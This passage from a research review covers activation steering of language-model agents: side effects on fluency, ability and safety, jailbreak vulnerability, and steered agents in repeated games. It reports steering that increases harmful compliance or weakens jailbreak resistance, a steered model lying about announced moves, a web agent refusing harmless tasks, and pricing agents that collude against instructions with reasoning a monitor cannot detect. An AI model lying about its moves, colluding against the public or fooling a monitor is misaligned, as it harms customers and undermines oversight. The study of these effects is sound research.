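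Preparing DRAS for one role of the Qwen model took 16.4 GB of memory and 43 quadrillion operations, compared with 45.3 GB and 374 quadrillion for fine-tuning. DRAS also requires examples of overstepping for every role, and a new team with different roles would need new vectors and probes.

The reduction in overstepping is far too large to be due to chance, but a program could get a high quality score without doing what the user asked. The score averages three measures: whether the program is free of placeholder code, whether it runs, and how similar the code's embedding is to the request's.

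The advantage of varying the strength is also less certain. Fixed-strength steering led to less overstepping than DRAS in both systems where Yang and colleagues compared them, and finished slightly sooner. DRAS scored about 0.02 higher on quality, but they give no margin of error for this difference. They report that fixed-strength steering occasionally made agents that were already keeping to their roles produce meaningless text, which would explain the lower quality. The on-or-off version led to the most overstepping of the three, perhaps because it does nothing at p = 0.4, where DRAS already applies 40% of its full strength.

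## Side effects of steering

Steering can achieve its aim and still have harmful side effects. In one case, it kept software agents in their roles but occasionally made them write meaningless text. These side effects fall into four groups, and a test for one group can miss the others.

| What suffers | Usual test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A judging model rates the text | Llama-3-8B wrote "BUT BE HUB CO" under strong cooperation steering |
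| General ability | Accuracy on academic questions or mathematics problems | Auto Steer cut Llama 8B's accuracy from 64% to 46% |
| Other safety behaviour | Rates of harmful compliance, needless refusal, biased answers and false statements | A probe direction made a web agent refuse harmless tasks along with harmful ones |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Harmful requests in a disguise that gets round safety training | Steering against needless refusals makes these disguises work more often |

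Speech and choices can also move apart, as they did under forgiveness steering, and none of these tests would detect that.

### Why one push moves several behaviours

Steering along any vector v also moves the activation along every direction that correlates with v. For example, if a direction for cooperation has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one for agreeing with whatever the user says, a push of 10 towards cooperation also moves the activation 3 towards agreement. Components at right angles to v don't change at that layer, but later layers can change them in response to the push.

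Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this overlap into a measure. They scale the activation h and the target direction d to length one, and require the steered activation x to have length one too. Steering changes the component along another feature f by f·(x − h). Collateral damage is the average square of this change over all the features other than the target:

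E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

The two sides are equal because (f·u)² is the same as uᵀffᵀu for any vector u, and only ffᵀ varies from feature to feature.

For a two-dimensional example, let h = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), and suppose the operator sets the component along d to 0.6. The steered activation is then x = (0.8, 0.6), a change of (−0.2, 0.6). If the model has two other features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their components change by −0.2 and 0.36, so the damage (the mean squared change) is (0.04 + 0.13)/2, or about 0.08. Steering the same distance away from d gives x = (0.8, −0.6), a change of (−0.2, −0.6). The components then change by −0.2 and −0.6, and the damage is 0.20. This is more than twice as much because the component along (0.6, 0.8) changes more.

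Nobody can list all of a real model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ by averaging hhᵀ over the model's activations on reference text. By this estimate, moving along a direction has large side effects if activations usually have large components along it. This is only a proxy, because activations can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the later layers.

In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The data points come from two steering methods at several strengths. Stronger steering tends to increase the damage and reduce accuracy, so any measure that grows with strength would probably correlate strongly with accuracy. A better test would compare changes to the activations that have the same length but different predicted damage.

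### Fluency and general ability

An operator could often use a prompt instead of steering, so the damage from steering needs comparing with the damage from prompting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to work each of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary instructions, and each concept had 72 pairs of training responses.

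GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. Other tests covered academic knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues put eleven of the losses on a common scale and averaged them into one side-effect score.

In both models, any activation-steering method that produced stronger concept expression than prompting also had a worse side-effect score. One of the most effective methods, A-PSR, learns directions for all layers and adjusts the steering strength for each activation. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Some steering methods beat prompting on individual ability tests, so the overall result depends partly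 on weighting all eleven losses equally.

The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts. For each method, Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose the strength with the best combined rating for concept, relevance and fluency. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the loss on English instructions and the second is the average loss on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions.

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
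|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| Optimised vector, preference loss (RePS) | 0.92 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.45 |
| Optimised vector, promotion loss | 0.71 | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.35, 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

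The linear probe and the autoencoder features are missing because the table leaves out methods that improved the combined rating by less than 0.1.

The mean-difference vector lost 0.83 points of fluency for each point of concept expression it gained, compared with 0.18 for RePS and 0.05 for A-PSR. More generally, methods that learned from the model's output had better trade-offs than those that took a direction from activations or an autoencoder. This may be partly because the output-based methods train on fluent responses, so a vector that breaks the model's grammar also raises the training loss.

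The task itself causes some loss of relevance, since an answer about cooking that has to mention legal terminology will stray from the question. However, prompting reduced relevance much less on the same task.

Side effects measured in English can understate those in other languages. Steering with the mean-difference vector induced the concepts about as strongly there as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled. An experimenter who checked only the intended behaviour would have concluded that the vector transferred well.

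Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. When they reversed the steering direction, these improvements disappeared or became losses. The changes must therefore depend on what the direction represents, since random disturbance would have much the same effect either way.

### Other safety behaviours

A steering vector meant to change one safety behaviour can change others without affecting fluency or reasoning. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to comply with harmful requests, make fewer false or unsupported statements, or show less bias. They pursued one aim at a time and checked whether other behaviours changed. Their 17 datasets also cover reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviour towards users, such as flattery.

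Three of their five methods start from a mean-difference direction but apply it differently:

- Difference-in-means (DIM) removes the activation's component along the direction throughout the model.
- Affine concept editing (ACE) replaces the component with a fixed value at one layer.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the direction at one layer.

The other two methods, PCA and LAT, add directions along which the training activations, or the differences between them, vary most. The study did not include trained probes, optimised vectors or autoencoder features.

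Siu and colleagues measure side effects by what they call entanglement. If yᵢ is the unsteered model's score on dataset i and yᵢ′ is the steered model's score, then over the n datasets outside the steering aim

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²)

Squaring the changes makes improvements count as much as losses. A method that makes a model 10 points less biased has the same entanglement on that dataset as one that makes it 10 points more biased. Entanglement therefore measures how imprecise a method is, but not whether its side effects are harmful.

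Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Steering towards harmful compliance also made the models agree with users more uncritically and do more to prolong conversations. In Llama it greatly increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgement, but in Qwen it had almost no effect on either.

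Some side effects changed direction between models, so those found in one model are a poor guide to those in another. When Siu and colleagues steered against statements that contradict the given text, Gemma became more left-leaning and Llama more right-leaning. Removing the refusal direction with DIM improved honesty in Llama and Qwen by making them less likely to distort an opinion when rewording it.

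Siu and colleagues also divide each method's effect on its target by its entanglement. The following table gives this ratio for each aim and model, where higher is better. They give no ratio for DIM on harmful compliance in Gemma.

| Aim and model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful compliance, Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| More harmful compliance, Llama | 6.50 | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
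| More harmful compliance, Qwen | 4.48 | 9.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Fewer false statements, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Fewer false statements, Llama | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
| Fewer false statements, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Less bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Less bias, Llama | 5.46 | 4.08 | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Less bias, Qwen | 6.76 | 2.09 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 8.70 |

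How a direction is applied seems to matter a great deal for harmful compliance. DIM, ACE and CAA all use mean differences, but in Llama their ratios were 6.50, 7.72 and 0.87. CAA also builds its direction from multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the gap.

A negative ratio means that steering moved the target behaviour the wrong way, because entanglement cannot be negative. Siu and colleagues instead interpret it as entanglement growing more than the target behaviour improves. Steering that does very little can still have a high ratio. For example, LAT has the best ratio for bias in Qwen, although no method's effect on bias reached 20%.

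Two steering methods can achieve similar gains but have different side effects. In Llama, both CAA and PCA improved accuracy on questions from Wikipedia by about 50%. PCA also reduced statements that contradict the given text, while CAA increased them.

By default, Siu and colleagues discard settings that change the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The 0.1 threshold is at least 35 times Sadeghi and Becker's budgets, although the two studies measure divergence on different text.

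Gated steering reduced side effects in some cases. For harmful compliance, it had as much effect as unfiltered steering in all three models, and entanglement was closer to the level with filtered steering. It did badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the gate's threshold, so the gate opened too often. In Llama, gated steering against false statements still made the model more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

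### Resistance to adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do something it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play an all-powerful character. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks even when the model still refuses plain harmful requests.

One study aimed to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It built steering vectors from 256 training examples for four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. To preserve proper refusals, the examples of wanted behaviour also included refusals of harmful requests. The study used separate validation examples to choose the steering strength that most increased answers to harmless requests without increasing answers to harmful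 ones.

They tested a mean-difference vector, a linear probe, an optimised vector, ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation. ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the behaviour and to produce it. Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for needless refusals, subtracts the part that overlaps with the direction for proper refusals, and removes the resulting direction from the activation.

After steering, the models mostly still refused plain harmful requests. The largest drop in the safety score was 10 points, for the probe in Llama-8B. Goyal and Daumé then combined each of 25 jailbreak prompts with each of 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 combinations. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered, and the second is its safety score under jailbreaks, out of 100. The rows for steering methods show changes from the unsteered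 model.

| Method | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Llama-3B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84, 55 | 84, 60 | 68, 92 | 63, 60 |
| Mean difference | +8, −28 | +10, −16 | +32, −15 | +18, −16 |
| Linear probe | +10, −30 | +10, −14 | +29, −8 | +11, −12 |
| Optimised vector | +4, −19 | +4, −5 | +16, −9 | +14, −16 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5, −23 | +10, −18 | +28, −11 | +15, −15 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9, −25 | +7, −12 | +28, −9 | +9, −10 |

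Every method lowered the jailbreak score in every model. The trade-off between gains on harmless requests and losses under jailbreaks depended more on the model than on the method. In Llama-8B, the probe raised the score on harmless requests by 10 points and lowered the jailbreak score by 30. In Llama-3B, it raised the harmless-request score by 29 and lowered the jailbreak score by only 8.

Protecting one related behaviour through partial orthogonalisation has limits. The safety score fell by at most 3 points on plain harmful requests, but by 9 to 25 points under jailbreaks.

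To explain the losses, Goyal and Daumé projected Qwen's activations onto the two directions along which the activations varied most. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Steering the model to answer harmless requests can therefore also make it answer harmful ones that use jailbreaks.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along a refusal direction is above 0. Suppose also that this component is 5 for a request for bomb instructions, but only 1 for the same request inside a jailbreak and 1 for the prop-knife request. Steering by −2 lets the model answer the prop-knife request while still refusing the plain bomb request, which falls to 3. But it also lowers the jailbreak request to −1, so the model answers it. Tests with plain harmful requests would miss this problem because those requests start far from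 the threshold.

The optimised vector was the only method that seriously damaged general ability. In Qwen, it cut accuracy on academic questions from 62% to 33%. When Goyal and Daumé trained it without the extra examples of refusal, accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the jailbreak score fell by 22 instead of 5. The extra examples may have required too much of a single vector, which had to make some answers and some refusals more likely at once. The strength may also have contributed, because the training loss adds the vector at strength 1, while they list a strength of 3 for Qwen.

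Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow text in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The steered models followed relevant corrections more often and still answered ordinary questions accurately, but they were also more easily misled by irrelevant or misleading text in the prompt.

### Weighting the push by activation statistics

Nguyen and colleagues use their measure of collateral damage to choose a better steering intervention. Their method, COAST, searches all activations of length one that have the required component along the direction d for the one that causes the least damage.

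In two dimensions there are only two such activations, so there is little choice. In three dimensions they form a circle. Let h = (1, 0, 0) and d = (0, 0, 1), and suppose the required component is again 0.6. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Now suppose Σ has 1s on its diagonal, 0.5 for the pairing of the second and third entries, and 0s elsewhere. Raising the third entry then does less damage if the second entry falls. The straight rotation has a damage of 0.40. The best choice, about (0.77, −0.23, 0.6), moves the activation further but disturbs the other features less, with a damage of 0.33.

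Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests while the models answered questions from six benchmarks. At the same rate of harmful compliance, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered with plain addition. Comparing COAST with straight rotation shows how much of this gain comes from the weighting. The figures are averages over the whole range of steering strengths.

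| Model | Harmful compliance, rotation | Harmful compliance, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

COAST's weighting made almost no difference. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so accuracy differences of about 0.3 points are too small to interpret. Nearly all of COAST's advantage over addition seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which straight rotation also does. COAST did not consistently weaken the steering effect compared with rotation, and it slowed text generation by only 0.9% to 4.0% compared with no steering.

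Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest why activation statistics help so little. If the length of the push is not fixed, the least damaging push for a given movement along d is proportional to Σ⁻¹d. When d is a mean-difference vector, this is almost the formula for the best linear detector. If activation statistics predicted disturbance well, such detectors should have steered better than the mean difference at equal side effects, but they were much weaker for truthfulness. The formulas match only loosely, because a detector uses the variation within each class of examples and COAST uses activations on general text. Still, a better weighting would probably need to be based on how the model's predictions respond to a push.

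### Protecting attention

Steering can also make a model overlook facts in its prompt. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trace this to the model's attention mechanism. They study vectors added to the queries inside attention heads, whereas most of the experiments on economic games change the residual stream.

An attention head compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each earlier token j. It computes a score q·kⱼ/√m, where m is the length of the lists, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Adding λr to the query changes the gap between the scores of tokens a and b by

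λ r·(k_a − k_b)/√m

If steering raises every attention score by the same amount, the attention weights don't change. But suppose a head attends to only two tokens, a payoff with a score of 2 and a filler word with a score of 0. The payoff then gets 88% of the attention. If steering makes the two scores equal, the payoff's share falls to 50%.

In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering did so more often. One model that Luo and colleagues had steered towards power-seeking wrote that a mathematics problem did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

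Removing every part of r that changes the relative scores would fix the problem, but it would also remove the steering effect. When Luo and colleagues removed directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the effect disappeared. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of r that most strongly shift attention between important and unimportant tokens, and only in the 20% of heads where this problem is worst.

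The tests used Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, the behaviour score is the average for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), on a scale from 1 to 4. The ability score is the average for four benchmarks of instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Behaviour score | Truthfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
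| Mean difference, residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Mean difference, queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Gated mean difference | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

SKOP steered behaviour almost as strongly as ordinary query steering and reduced the loss of ability from 33 points to 4. It scored 11 points lower on truthfulness than steering the residual stream. Luo and colleagues set each method's strength for the largest effect on behaviour and steered many layers at once, so the other methods lost more ability than they would at more cautious settings. However, SKOP preserved more ability than ordinary query steering across the whole range of strengths they tested.

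The benefit was also large in long prompts. Luo and colleagues hid values in texts of up to 16,000 tokens and asked the model to retrieve them while steering it to put its answers in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 98% without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP. SKOP also produced the quotation marks more often, in 72% of answers compared with 36%.

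SKOP does not yet apply to most cooperation vectors, because they are added to the residual stream. This affects the queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers together, so the formula for the score gap no longer describes the whole effect.

### Damage that matters for agents

All of these measurements come from single models responding to prompts with no other agent present, so they can miss damage that would matter in a game or a shared task.

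None of the benchmarks requires the model to use a tool. A steered agent could write fluently and answer academic questions well but still choose the wrong tool, enter the wrong payment amount or skip a confirmation step. The steered web agent said it would not search for bananas and then clicked the link for fresh fruit, so checking the text alone is not enough. An experimenter could give the steered and unsteered agents the same harmless tasks and compare their actions.

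Steering might also make agents worse at bargaining. In Siu and colleagues' tests, it changed social behaviour more than it changed reasoning, and an agent that agrees more readily with users may also concede more readily to other agents. The lowest offer an agent accepts in the Ultimatum Game, or the price it gets as a seller, would directly measure how much money it gives away, which a test for flattery does not.

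In repeated games, an agent also has to keep track of what the other player has done. The retrieval results suggest that steering could interfere with this as the record grows. If steering made an agent misread the record in 2% of rounds, independently each time, the agent would have a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 rounds. Wrongly believing that the other player had defected could start a cycle of retaliation, which would look as if steering had failed to make the agent cooperative. Asking the steered agent to list the other player's last few moves would help show whether its willingness to cooperate had changed or it had lost track of the game.

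## What happens when a steered agent meets other agents

A steered agent's extra cooperation can raise both players' payoffs if its partner cooperates in return, but the steered agent loses points if the partner doesn't. Very few experiments have put a steered agent into a repeated game, so part of the evidence comes from simple calculations and from unsteered agents.

### Ten rounds against a defector

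Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose it plays ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, with the same payoffs as before (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Tit-for-tat earns 0 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. An agent steered so strongly that it always cooperates earns 0 in total, and the defector earns 50.

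The table shows the agent's total payoff and then the opponent's.

| Agent | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0, 50 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9, 14 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Always defects | 10, 10 | 14, 9 | 50, 0 |

Against the opponent that always defects, the agent that always cooperates has a cooperation rate of 100%, while tit-for-tat has a rate of 10%. A study that reports only this rate would therefore rank the exploited agent first. Both strategies earn the same against the other two opponents, so always cooperating brings no benefit to offset being exploited by the defector.

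Always cooperating also gives opponents a reason to defect. Against an agent that always cooperates, an opponent earns 50 by defecting throughout and 30 by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the opponent earns 14 by defecting throughout and 30 by cooperating.

Some forgiveness is still useful. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. An agent that sometimes cooperates after a defection can break this cycle. If it cooperates after 10% of defections, it loses only 0.1 points per round against a constant defector, which gains 0.4. A good target for steering is therefore an agent that nearly always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and only occasionally after its partner defects.

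### What a constant push does to retaliation

This target describes how an agent responds to its opponent's previous move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) calls a model a strict reciprocator if its probability of cooperating is above 0.60 after its opponent cooperated and below 0.10 after its opponent defected.

A constant steering vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount in both situations. Suppose this raises the log-odds of cooperating equally in each. The table shows the effect on two hypothetical agents.

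| Agent | Rise in log-odds | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Reciprocator | 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Reciprocator | 4 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Habitual defector | 0 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Habitual defector | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The push makes the first agent exploitable. It makes the second a strict reciprocator, because that agent already distinguished between the two situations but was too inclined to defect for the difference to show. An agent that cooperates equally often in both situations will still do so after a constant push. Under this assumption, which real models may not satisfy, a constant vector can reveal conditional cooperation but not create it.

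Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested the clamp on Llama-3-8B only with prompts in which both players had been defecting. It raised cooperation in a situation where tit-for-tat would defect. Repeating the test with a cooperative opponent would show whether the clamped model still responds differently to cooperative and defecting opponents.

An agent can also look reciprocal when it is merely consistent. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates the two by using both players' previous moves. If p_CD is the probability of cooperating after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and the other three are named in the same way, then

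reciprocity = ½(p_CC + p_DC) − ½(p_CD + p_DD)

Tit-for-tat scores 1 for reciprocity, and an agent that always repeats its own last move scores 0. The models' choices depended more on their own previous moves than on their partners'. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen, which cooperated less after its partner had cooperated.

An operator could steer an agent towards cooperation after its partner cooperates and stop steering after the partner defects. This would add little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the harness already records every move and could play tit-for-tat without a model. It would be more useful in a negotiation, where a probe would have to detect from the conversation that the other side had broken a promise.

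Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used prompting instead of steering in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies for the repeated game in advance, then had GPT-4o turn these into programs. Most of the strategies they requested as "cooperative" started by cooperating and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in nearly every round against one another, but in only 37% of rounds against its aggressive ones. They still scored less than the aggressive strategies, at 1.55 points per round compared with 2.09. A steering vector for conditional cooperation would need to improve on this baseline.

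### Agreeable agents in the repeated game

Sun and Zhang's experiments with altruism vectors could not reveal exploitation, because their games lasted one round and had no second agent. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) tested steered agents over ten rounds. They used contrasting prompts to build a vector for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They added each vector to Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, at a strength of 3.5 in either direction. The model reasoned about the game before each move.

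The payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better. Each player served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, it went free and the other served five. In the first experiment, the opponent always cooperated, always defected or chose at random, defecting with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness lowered the median rate of unprovoked defection against an opponent that always cooperated to zero. Steering towards agreeableness or conscientiousness also made the model easier to exploit, and agreeableness had the largest effect. The table gives median rates for agreeableness.

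| Measure | Opponent | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates although the opponent defects | Always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Defects in response to a defection | Random | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Cooperates once the opponent returns to cooperation | Random | 0.00 | 0.75 |

An agent that cooperates in 44% of ten rounds with a constant defector gets about 39 years in prison, and the defector gets about 17. If the agent always defected, each would get 30.

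The last two rows cover reciprocity. With the random opponent, the steered model cooperated about 75% of the time after a defection and about 75% once the opponent had returned to cooperation. The unsteered model cooperated in neither case. The vector seems to have raised the general level of cooperation without making it depend on the opponent's last move, as a constant push would. The steered model's behaviour still varied with the opponent, since it always cooperated with the constant cooperator but did so in fewer than half of the rounds with the constant defector. It may have responded more to the opponent's long-run record than to single moves.

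In a second experiment, the players announced their moves before each round. Ong and colleagues counted a lie whenever the model's action differed from its announcement. The unsteered model lied in 70% of rounds. Steering towards agreeableness lowered this to zero with an altruistic opponent and 10% with a selfish one, and steering towards conscientiousness lowered it to 10% and 20% respectively. These drops may follow from increased cooperation rather than be a separate gain in honesty, because an agent that announces "cooperate" and always cooperates never lies by this measure. A selfish opponent can also use such an agent's announcements to learn when defecting is safe.

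When two agents steered towards agreeableness played each other, they served 60% fewer years between them than an unsteered pair. A pair serves between 20 and 60 years over ten rounds, so a 60% reduction is possible only if the unsteered pair served at least 50 years and the steered pair at most 24. The steered agents must therefore have both cooperated in at least 87% of rounds, compared with at most 25% for the unsteered agents. But across all pairings, agents steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness individually served the most time.

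Steering is sometimes meant to make the steered agent lose, as when Herbster and colleagues made the impostors in *Among Us* more honest. If an agent negotiating for a customer lost in the same way, the steering would have failed. A loss for one agent matters less in Yang and colleagues' software teams, because the members share a goal.

Ong and colleagues tested one model with one set of payoffs and actions named "cooperate" and "defect". They also used the same strength for every trait, which does not equalise side effects, so the ranking of traits may partly reflect which vectors changed the model most.

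### One defector in a pair

Steering might be applied to only some of the agents in a group, so it matters how one agent's conduct affects its partners. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide indirect evidence from unsteered models. They paired Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects in the named Prisoner's Dilemma, with Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and paired the larger models with one another. Each of the 12 ordered pairings played ten games of 50 rounds.

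Every pair of larger models cooperated in every round, giving a Nash distance of 2.00. Every pair that included the 8B model fell into mutual defection, with an average distance of 0.07 to 0.09. If the 8B model never cooperated, a distance of 0.07 means that its partner cooperated in about 5% of rounds (0.07/√2). The larger models would then have stopped cooperating after two or three rounds, whereas tit-for-tat would have stopped after one.

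Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion because a defecting model causes its partner to stop cooperating. Defecting in return also protects the partner. Over 50 rounds against a constant defector, a model that cooperates for two rounds and then defects earns 48 points, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

Steering the 8B model to cooperate might be enough to keep both players cooperating, because its partners already cooperate with cooperative models. Steering a larger model towards more cooperation could instead remove the retaliation that protects it. Both predictions are inferences, because these games involved no steering.

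These models also answered with only the name of an action. When they reasoned first, both patterns weakened and results varied much more between runs. Reasoning alone made two copies of Llama-3-70B stop cooperating and defect in almost every round.

In the Battle of the Sexes, 11 of the 12 pairings met mostly or always at Player A's favourite venue, whichever model was Player A. This venue also came first in the list of actions, so it is unclear whether the player's position or the order of the list caused the result. An experimenter should test a steered agent in both positions, or an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of steering.

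### How interaction enlarges small changes

A change that hardly matters against a fixed opponent can matter much more when two models respond to each other. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this with prompts in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They gave models the same strategic persona in either plain or more descriptive wording, and compared cooperation rates over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played against four fixed strategies (tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection) and against a copy of itself. The table gives the average size of the change in cooperation against the fixed strategies, the change between copies, and the difference between the two.

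| Model | Fixed opponents | Two copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 points | 75 points | +48 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | +46 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | +29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | – | −9 points |

Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the plain persona and 23% with the descriptive one. With 30 games per condition, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's difference of 48 points runs from 33 to 62. Changing the persona had a smaller effect between copies of DeepSeek than against fixed opponents, so interaction does not always increase the effect.

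Reciprocity offers one explanation. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. If the partner's long-run cooperation rate is b, the agent's own rate is

a = q + (p − q)b

For two identical agents, a equals b, which gives

a = q / (1 − (p − q))

Two agents play repeated rounds, and each cooperates with probability p if the other cooperated in the last round and q if it defected. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, each cooperates in 50% of rounds in the long run. If steering raises p and q by 0.05 in both agents, the rate becomes 0.15/0.2, or 75%. Against an opponent that ignores the agent's moves, the same steering adds only 5 percentage points. Steering just one agent raises its own rate to 64% and its partner's to 61%, so much of the increase in cooperation comes from the unsteered agent.

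If p is smaller than q, interaction shrinks the change instead. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, raising both by 0.05 in both agents adds about 4 points. Ye and colleagues do not attribute DeepSeek's result to negative reciprocity, and other causes are possible. Their comparison also changed both players' personas when two copies played each other, but only one player's persona when the opponent was fixed, so part of the larger effect comes from changing two agents instead of one.

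These experiments changed prompts, not activations, so they do not show how much interaction enlarges the effect of a steering vector, but they are a reason to measure that effect in both settings. When copies of the same model interacted, the largest effect of changing the persona's format ranged from 8 points in DeepSeek to 78 in Claude Haiku. A gain from steering shown with only one format could therefore disappear with another.

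### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents can also cooperate against the interests of people outside the game. Suppose two shops each choose between a high and a low price. Both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. This is a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means keeping prices high. A vector that makes agents more cooperative in general could therefore help sellers collude.

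*Position* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that pricing agents running on DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude without an explicit agreement, even when their prompts told them not to. Steering the agents' chain of thought could make them either extremely collusive or highly competitive, and another language model could not detect the difference from the meaning of the written reasoning. The paper therefore argues for certifying agents by how they behave in representative markets. It also gives preliminary evidence that steering towards competition can generalise. It does not compare the steering vectors used in cooperation experiments, but its results are a reason not to judge a steered agent by its explanations.

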